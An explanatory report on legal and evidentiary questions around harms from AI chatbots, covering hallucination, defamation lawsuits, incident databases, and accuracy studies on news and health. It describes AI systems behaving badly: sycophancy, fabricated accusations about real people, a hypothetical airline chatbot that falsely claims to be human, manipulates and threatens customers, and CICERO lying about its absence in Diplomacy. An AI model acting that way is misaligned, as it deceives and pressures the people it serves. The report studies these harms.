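# Harms from AI Speech Products: Inaccuracy, Deception, Manipulation, Coercion, Discrimination, and the Case for Regulation

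## Language systems, free speech law and what counts as a documented harm

An AI speech product is a system that a company offers to users mainly to generate language. The term covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, companion apps such as Replika, the AI-written answers above search results, and language agents, which carry out tasks by writing messages and commands. About half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law.

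Text from these products has misled people, damaged reputations and pressured users. When someone sues over this text or tries to regulate it, the company can try to invoke freedom of speech, a defence not available to a ladder manufacturer, for example. Whether this defence should work depends partly on constitutional doctrine and partly on how well the harm is documented.

### How a language model produces text

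ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, took its replies from a script, so even an odd sentence came from a template a programmer had written. Modern chatbots run on large language models, which have no script. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) describes how they produce text. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a very large mathematical function, takes in the tokens and computes which ones are likely to come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. Most products pick with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

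The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) explains that in pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across massive collections of text. People then judge the model's answers, and developers train it further to produce the kind they prefer. Many products also look up web pages or company documents and add them to the model's input. This can improve accuracy, but the model still composes the reply token by token.

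None of this training rewards truth directly. Pretraining rewards resemblance to human writing, and a false sentence can resemble it as well as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing a hard exam. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model tuned to the score should always guess. Human judges also encourage guessing, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). One result is hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no source. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a chatbot that cited a nonexistent biomedical article on ticks. People also tend to like answers that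 agree with them, so tuning on approval can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

Nobody chooses the exact wording of a language system's output. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) that in April 2023 ChatGPT agreed to write him a false advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, but refused the same day to write one for chocolate brownies. Presumably no employee of OpenAI, its developer, had decided that aspirin was acceptable and brownies were not. The company did choose the training data, the behaviour to reward and the filters, which gave it control over the system's tendencies but not over individual sentences. Much of the legal dispute is over whether that control makes a company responsible for a sentence, or makes it the sentence's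 speaker.

### The parties, and one example

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported AI harms. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines the developer as whoever built, trained or supplied the technology, and the deployer as whoever selected or operated it in the real setting. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The user is the person who types. The output may also describe a third person, who may never have opened the product, accepted its terms or seen its warnings.

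Suppose an airline's website has a chatbot that runs on an AI company's model, and a customer writes in about a cancelled trip. The chatbot is inaccurate if it tells her she has 90 days to claim a refund when the airline allows 30. It is deceptive if she asks whether she has reached a person and it says it is a human agent called Daniel. It is manipulative if it sells her an upgrade by suggesting that a caring mother would not put her children in the cheap seats. It is coercive if she declines the upgrade on her next trip and it threatens to cancel her booking unless she pays. It discriminates if it offers smaller vouchers to customers who write in a dialect than to customers who make the same complaint in standard English.

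These harms leave different evidence. A saved transcript would prove the misstatement when compared with the airline's actual rule. The transcript would also show the threat and the system's false claim to be human, but it would not prove that guilt led the customer to buy. The voucher gap would appear only when someone compared many conversations.

### The legal vocabulary

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech" mainly against government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains. A developer that stops its own chatbot from discussing a topic therefore ordinarily violates nobody's First Amendment rights, but a statute requiring the developer to do so might. The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a court exercises state power when it enforces libel law, so the First Amendment applied even to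 a private lawsuit in which an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over errors in a newspaper advertisement. That holding now matters a good deal to AI companies. Tone's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026), written for the free speech group FIRE, cites one tracker's count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

Lawyers distinguish coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to something at all, from protection, which is whether covered speech is shielded from a particular law or lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the First Amendment covers video games because they communicate ideas, but that did not make every video game immune from every law. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks applied the distinction to chatbots, saying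 that even if their output is speech, it does not automatically get constitutional protection.

The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* lists kinds of speech that receive no protection, including four that matter here. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A public figure who sues for defamation must also prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Fraud is a knowing falsehood that obtains money or another benefit from its victim. A true threat is a serious statement of intent to commit unlawful violence. Incitement is speech directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it.

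Sunstein starts from the principle that speech in these categories stays unprotected when an AI system produces it, but that principle has limits. Several of the categories depend on what the speaker knew or intended, and a court cannot call a model to testify. Sunstein therefore looks to whether the people behind the system were reckless or negligent. The categories are also narrow. The airline's wrong refund rule is not fraud if nobody at the airline knew the chatbot would state it. The threat to cancel a booking is not a true threat, because it involves no violence, though it might amount to extortion, which is also unprotected.

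For speech outside those categories, the outcome usually depends on the level of scrutiny a court applies. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes the two main tests. A law that targets speech because of its topic or message is content based and normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not burden speech substantially more than necessary. In Sunstein's examples, a ban on AI statements about foreign policy would be content based and presumptively invalid, while a rule that language models must comply with general privacy law would probably stand. A ban on negative statements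 about the president would be the hardest to defend because it discriminates by viewpoint.

It is harder to tell whether a real statute is content based. A trial court held that a Utah law was, because it singled out sites where users interact socially. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that a similar definition in a Florida law was neutral, because it described a form of expression and not a subject. Legislators who write special rules for companion chatbots, which are designed for an ongoing personal relationship with the user, can expect the same argument. A law that compels a notice can also trigger strict scrutiny, although courts are more lenient with factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures.

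The listener's right is a person's own First Amendment right to receive speech, whoever or whatever produces it. Its best-known test was *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors sued because the US government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist they wanted to hear. Mandel had no rights of his own to assert. The Supreme Court accepted that the professors' First Amendment rights were at stake but ruled for the government because of its broad power to exclude foreigners. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the advocacy group TechFreedom, treats the listener's right as the strongest ground for protecting AI output. Atkinson and colleagues reply that if a model's output is not speech, its users have at most a weak right to receive it, and the Supreme Court has not decided the point.

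Section 230 is a separate protection, and an ordinary statute that Congress could amend. Enacted in 1996, it prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not the company. With a chatbot, it is unclear whether anybody else provided the text. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns that if the immunity extends to generated text, people whom a chatbot defames may be unable to sue the company behind it. The magazine Reason considers the chatbot itself the content provider, which would put its output outside Section 230, but calls the question hotly debated.

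### Grades of evidence

Proof of harm matters to the constitutional tests as well as to individual plaintiffs. Atkinson and colleagues quote a 1994 Supreme Court case that requires the government to show, even under intermediate scrutiny, that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". Public discussion of chatbots mixes evidence of very different strength, so each case needs a label showing how strong its evidence is.

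| Grade | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Court finding | A judge or jury weighed the evidence and decided the fact | Whether the same holds for other users or later versions |
| Settlement | The parties ended the dispute | Whether the allegations were true |
| Allegation | Someone made a specific claim, often in a court filing | Whatever the defendant disputes |
| Company admission | The company accepts that something happened | Contested causes, and figures that outsiders cannot check |
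| Incident report | A journalist, user or official described an event | Anything the source did not verify |
| Experiment | How a system or its users behaved under set conditions | Whether the effect appears, or lasts, in ordinary use |

The AI Incident Database makes similar distinctions in its wording. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to write "allegedly" for a pending lawsuit and to keep the word after a settlement without an admission of wrongdoing. Editors may state a violation as fact once a court or regulator has formally found one.

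When a judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit over a chatbot, the ruling does not establish that the chatbot hurt anyone. At that stage, the judge generally assumes that the complaint's facts are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy if they were. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned the suicide of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot. The court let the case proceed in May 2025. According to Figueroa's *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026), the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and no jury decided what part the chatbot had played. Most of the death and injury cases are likewise allegations or settlements. They can still provide evidence, since an authenticated chat log may show exactly what a system wrote to a user, even if it leaves open whether the words caused what followed.

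Little research exists that might fill the gap. Much of what is known about companionship with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, according to the Congressional Research Service. Disclosures are also biased, since companies that invest more in detecting abuse find more of it, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes.

### What incident databases collect

Two public collections supply many of the incident counts in this field. In the AI Incident Database, editors turn news stories, court filings and other documents into one record per event. Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 records between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo that reflects the editors' work as much as the timing of events. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically scans news coverage and attaches AI-generated labels. It listed about 18,935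 incidents and hazards in November 2026.

The OECD and the AI Incident Database count different things as AI incidents. The OECD's software labelled job cuts at the airline Qantas an AI incident. The AI Incident Database normally leaves out a chatbot's wrong answer if nobody relied on it.

Reports in the AI Incident Database grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the total for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed that for all of 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that such a rise proves little by itself, because a raw count depends on how readily people report harm, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does damage.

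Their worked example concerns chatbots and self-harm in the United States. A search of the OECD monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They then estimated that about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm took place in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in roughly 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. By these figures, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to about a third while their number grew. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for its own products to the whole market, and it counts poor replies, not injuries. Still, the comparison shows that the news-based record contains many entries for the same few tragedies and omits almost all of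 the ordinary failures.

Which harms get recorded depends on press coverage. Mengesha and colleagues find that news-based databases favour acute, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, finds that large, English-speaking AI companies are also over-represented. Coverage may also decline as AI becomes routine and chatbot mistakes stop being news. Companies hold fuller records of their own failures, but outsiders cannot analyse them, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. Mandatory reporting has so far done little to give outsiders access. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of some serious incidents but does not oblige authorities to publish them, and California's reporting law covers only a handful of developers and only catastrophic-scale events.

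Coding cases as data can also hide differences in the strength of the evidence. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children. They classified a 14-year-old Character.AI user's suicide as a loss of life, with over-reliance or misleading humanlike design as the main failure. They state that their codes record association, not cause, but someone who sees only the totals will not know this.

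Such a database would capture some of the airline chatbot's harms more often than others. A customer might post a screenshot of the threat to cancel her booking, and a newspaper might print it. The customer who bought an upgrade out of guilt may never think of it as an injury, and the one who got a smaller voucher has no way to know that others got more. A short list of incidents is therefore weak evidence that manipulation and discrimination are rare, and researchers have to rely more on experiments.

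## Inaccuracy: false answers to users and false statements about people

An AI speech product is inaccurate when it generates a false statement, whether or not anyone knows the statement is false or wants people to believe it. For example, an airline chatbot that wrongly promises customers 90 days to claim a refund is inaccurate even if everyone at the airline thinks it works perfectly. A transcript can prove that the chatbot made the false statement, but proving that the statement injured someone requires more evidence.

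A false answer can harm the user or the person it describes. A user who relies on it may lose money or a court case, or miss the right treatment for an illness. A person it describes may lose standing with people who believe it. Unlike the user, that person had no chance to check the answer, and has to sue for defamation, a claim that courts developed for human speakers.

### Why a model guesses

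Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" explain only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025, for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model generated 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

They argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes. Their proof compares generating true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements and plausible false ones in equal numbers, then sorts them with a language model, marking a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the sorting often goes wrong, the model must also generate falsehoods often:

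error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − miscalibration

For birthdays the ratio in brackets is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, is also small after pretraining, the paper argues. The minimum error rate therefore depends mainly on the sorting error. No pattern connects a name to a birthday, so the sorting is wrong about half the time for birthdays missing from the training data, and the minimum error rate for them approaches 100%.

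Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This matters for defamation because the training data contain very little about most people. Other errors are unrelated to rare facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten separate trials.

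Later training could teach a model to admit when it is unsure. To encourage this, Kalai and colleagues propose scoring tests with one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. If the deduction is one point, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so the model does better by abstaining. With this deduction, guessing raises the average score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. They want this rule in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, since a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

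Researchers disagree about how far any such fix can go. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, as well as evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The two findings are compatible, because a model that would be wrong about some questions can still decline to answer many of them. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements but would be useless, so a developer has to decide how often its product should answer when it may be wrong. A company that defends an error in court as unavoidable may therefore have to explain that decision.

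### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about reliance began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site where the policy excluded requests made after travel.

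Moffatt bought a ticket for $794.98 and, a few days later, a return ticket for $845.38, both in Canadian dollars. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, well within the 90 days, then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised to have it updated. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

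Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, and treated the dispute as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

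Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or have to check one against the other. Air Canada invoked its contract terms but never filed a copy.

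Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for the two flights. They would have cost $979.48 with bereavement fares of $380 each way plus taxes and charges. Rivers awarded the difference of $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

The decision is a formal finding, but it carries limited weight as a precedent. In a message to a legal mailing list, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The decision also doesn't establish that a language model hallucinated. Air Canada never disclosed how its chatbot worked, and the conversation happened almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the wrong answer may have come from a script. Rivers's reasoning would apply either way, but it fits best where a company's chatbot describes the company's own rules. If Moffatt had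 asked a general chatbot about Air Canada's fares, it would have been harder to argue that its developer owed a duty of care.

### Fabricated court citations

Lawyers have less excuse than a grieving airline customer for trusting a chatbot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

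Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025, and his database held 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

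Charlotin's entries are unusually good evidence, since each rests on a legal decision. But they are a poor measure of the total, because a fabricated citation enters the database only if somebody notices it and a court writes about it. Coverage is also best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 by a little over halfway through the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Meanwhile, AI use has probably grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people are using AI and fewer are getting caught citing invented cases,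 the rate per filing has probably dropped. Better models may not be the only cause, because several years of sanctions have also given lawyers a reason to check their citations.

Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to catch. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers software that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it cannot find. It cannot determine whether a real case supports the argument. Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that looked like ordinary legal work but conceded points the client did not need to give up, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

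Looking up real documents before answering does not remove the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that do this still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A tool can retrieve a genuine judgment and then misstate what the judge decided. Part of the fall in Charlotin's numbers may therefore reflect a shift from errors that a clerk can find in seconds to errors that can be found only by reading the case.

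### News

Court records cannot show how often chatbots are wrong, because nobody counts the correct answers. An error rate can be calculated from the largest test of answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Working in 14 languages, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected the answers in May and June 2025. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

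They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%. The 45% is not the share of answers that were false, because a true answer can link to a page that does not support it. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20%. Gemini raised the average a good deal, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

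Results varied with the question. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories and on disputed topics where they needed to attribute claims. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as factual reporting, credited it to Radio France and linked to a video from a different news organisation.

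The results call for some caution because the questions told each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences and that used the study to call for regulation. Still, the study found that, among the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The chatbots refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3%, so they rarely took the option that Kalai and colleagues want scoring to reward.

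Those products are now several model generations old, and tests from 2026 show better but uneven results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the sensitive civic questions. The errors tended to be about time and place. Some chatbots gave an outdated policy or figure as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Someone checking an entitlement could lose money because of either mistake.

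The way a company presents generated text also seems to matter. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested how chatbots, search engines and the AI summaries above search results handled false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than ordinary search engines, but the AI summaries did worse. Many people see those summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot.

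More people are now exposed to whatever errors remain. The Reuters Institute's annual survey found that 7% of respondents used chatbots for news in 2025, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) puts the 2026 figure at 10%.

### Health advice

A test that scores only a chatbot's answers can miss what happens when people try to use them. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read descriptions of medical situations and had to name a likely condition and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use.

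When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants left out important symptoms and did not always pick up a model's correct suggestions.

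The experiment used 2024 models, and its participants were acting out a scenario, not describing their own symptoms. Newer models may respond with better questions. But the 2024 models could already identify most of the conditions, so a higher score on a medical exam would not by itself close the gap. The experiment also shows how hard it can be to prove what caused an injury. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued over health advice from a chatbot. The suit's claims are allegations, and such a case can depend on what the user typed as well as what the chatbot answered.

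### How defamation law applies to a machine

Delaware's test for defamation is typical of American law. The plaintiff must show that a defamatory statement about them was published to a third party, that the third party understood it to be defamatory, and that the plaintiff was injured. The statement must also be false, and the defendant must have been at fault. Three lawsuits show where these requirements become difficult to apply when no person wrote the statement.

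In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT generated a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been sued over allegations of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 the judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, ruling for the company on the evidence without a trial.

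The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for $15 million. He had brought a similar case against Meta, which ended in a settlement. His complaint against Google lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including claims that at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, that he had joined the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

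Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, one of the generated summaries above its search results. The company alleges that the summary falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result.

Falsity is the easiest element of a defamation claim to prove. Google did not contend that the 22 statements about Starbuck were true, and he alleges that its AI also invented the sources. But a plaintiff needs to save the AI's exact words, because the same question may produce a different accusation the next day.

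Publication is harder to prove against a chatbot company than against a newspaper. Courts can presume that somebody read a newspaper, which prints one text for everybody, but a chatbot composes a new text for each user, and the company holds the records of who received what. A plaintiff who gets a libel by questioning the chatbot about himself has not shown publication, because nobody else has seen it. Walters could at least name a recipient, Riehl. Starbuck relied on two unnamed people who had asked him about the accusations, on a general claim that his children and colleagues had received them, and on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted this as enough for now but noted that Starbuck might struggle to prove it later.

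Fault is the hardest part of defamation law to apply to a machine. A public figure must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, those people are reporters and editors who read the story, but nobody at OpenAI had read the sentence about Walters before Riehl did. Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could hallucinate and marketed it as a research tool anyway. The Georgia judge found no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this particular output would probably be false. According to Gibson Dunn (2025), which represented OpenAI, she also found no negligence, a lower standard of fault, because the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations and took great care to warn users about them.

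On that reasoning, a company is almost never liable for the first hallucination about a public figure. A complaint can change this by telling the company about a specific falsehood. Starbuck alleges that he wrote publicly to Google and its executives in December 2023 and February 2024, and that a Google employee who tried to help him then resigned. He says Google's legal department received two further letters, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit came after those letters. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025), Google's spokesman said in October 2025 that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, which the company had addressed in 2023. That does not account for statements that Starbuck dates to late 2025.

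An editor who is notified that an article is false can take it down, but Google would have to stop its models from generating a set of related accusations in any wording. Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have done this. Adams found no rule that required him to explain it at such an early stage. She also left open whether the legal department counted among the people responsible for the output. If the case reaches trial, evidence about filters and corrections will be important, because a company that could have blocked the accusations and chose not to looks much more culpable than one that tried and failed.

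A plaintiff who is not a public figure can win more easily, because the Constitution generally permits liability for negligence in such cases. That could help Wolf River if the court decides it is not a public figure. It could also help the many people who rarely appear in a model's training data, about whom Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts more errors.

Damage depends on who saw the statement and what they did. Riehl did not believe the claim about Walters, and the Georgia judge held that Walters could recover nothing. Starbuck says he fears attacks on his family. Google wanted Adams to apply Tennessee law, which does not presume damage, but she held that emotional distress was enough under that law. Wolf River's alleged cancellations would be the most concrete injury of the three, if it can show that the customers left because of the summary.

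The rulings in Walters and Starbuck are consistent, although one plaintiff lost and the other may continue. The Georgia judge ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams was deciding only a motion to dismiss, and Delaware courts ask at that stage whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed, a lower bar than the plausibility that federal courts require. Google had also assumed, for its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so she did not decide that question. In the Hoover Institution's discussion *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), legal scholars point to Delaware's unusually permissive pleading rules and explain why they think Section 230 would not protect Google.

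### Does a disclaimer defeat the claim?

AI companies warn users that their products make mistakes. OpenAI and Google have both argued that a reasonable reader who has seen such a warning would not take the output as fact, so the output cannot defame anyone. OpenAI won with this argument, but it also had evidence of which warnings Riehl had seen, and Gibson Dunn writes that his conversation was "rife with red flags". Google asked for the same result without such evidence, and Adams refused because she could not tell what its disclaimer said, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it. She added that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader actually believed the statement.

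Surveys suggest that many people believe what chatbots generate. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). These surveys asked about information in general, and the legal test concerns a reasonable reader, who may be more careful than the average one. But a court would need a good reason to treat a third of adults as unreasonable.

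The argument is also logically weak because a warning that some answers are wrong does not tell the reader which ones. People plan picnics around weather forecasts they know to be fallible, and an employer who reads that a job applicant has an assault conviction may reject the applicant without being certain it is true. Companies sell these products on the basis that the answers are usually worth having. The person accused never agreed to the disclaimer. If a general disclaimer were always enough, no chatbot output could be defamatory, however specific the accusation and however many times the victim had complained.

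A warning should carry more weight when it concerns the specific answer being read. If a chatbot's reply includes a notice that it could not open the document it is summarising, the reader has a specific reason to doubt the summary. Much of OpenAI's case relied on circumstances like these. Such circumstances are less likely to help Google in a case about an AI Overview, which appears as a short, finished answer at the top of a page that people consult for facts.

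Disclaimers can also serve as evidence about fault. A company that warns users prominently can argue that it took reasonable care and was not reckless. That argument is sensible for accidental errors, but it does little for a company that knows about a particular false accusation and lets its product continue to generate it. Google cited no case on how a disclaimer would affect a claim of deliberate falsehood.

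### Can a chatbot testify against its maker?

One of Starbuck's arguments for actual malice, discussed in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), treats output from Google's AI as an admission. His complaint alleges that the AI generated a statement that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" intended to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the statement.

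Adams called the theory sensational but declined to dismiss it. She had no evidence about how the system worked, so she would not rule out that it could review and understand its own programming and had reported on it accurately. She took the same approach to the figure of 2,843,917 users, although Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a number from an AI he accused of routinely misrepresenting him.

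This description of how language models work is very generous to Starbuck. A model generates an account of its own design the same way it generates a stranger's birthday. It has no access to what executives intended unless this appears in its training data or input, and it cannot count other users' conversations unless the company connects it to those records. An exact figure such as 2,843,917 can look authoritative and still be wrong, as when DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Sycophancy makes a chatbot's admission of bias even less reliable, because a user who keeps asking whether it is biased against him may eventually get the answer he expects.

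The claim is easy to test once Starbuck can demand documents from Google. Training instructions, filter settings and internal messages would show whether anyone designed the system to harm him, and server logs might show how many people received the accusations. He will not need the chatbot's output as evidence if those records support him, and a jury should otherwise give that output no more weight than the claim that he shot a man in the leg.

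## Deception: false beliefs about who or what is speaking

Starbuck accuses Google of designing its AI to harm him. Such a purpose ordinarily separates deception from a mistake, but it is hard to find in a product whose sentences nobody chose. It is hardest to find when an AI speech product misrepresents itself, as when a companion chatbot claims to be a woman in New York or a role-playing character claims to hold a medical licence.

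### Does anyone have to mean it?

Philosophers traditionally define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to believe something that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that deceiving requires success, so a lie that fools nobody is only attempted deception. It does not require a false statement, since an unmarried man can deceive people by wearing a wedding ring. Some philosophers also count it as deception when a speaker who has no idea whether a bridge is safe convinces a friend that it is, and the bridge turns out to be unsafe. That broader definition could cover a company that doesn't care whether its chatbot's claims are true, but only if somebody intends the user to believe them.

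Researchers who study AI often look only at behaviour, which avoids the question of whether a system has beliefs or goals. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to reach some outcome other than the truth. They look for a regular pattern of falsehoods that promotes some outcome, such as winning. One of their examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. CICERO once went offline for ten minutes, and when a human player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues argue that even if a language model only plays roles, some of those roles are deceptive.

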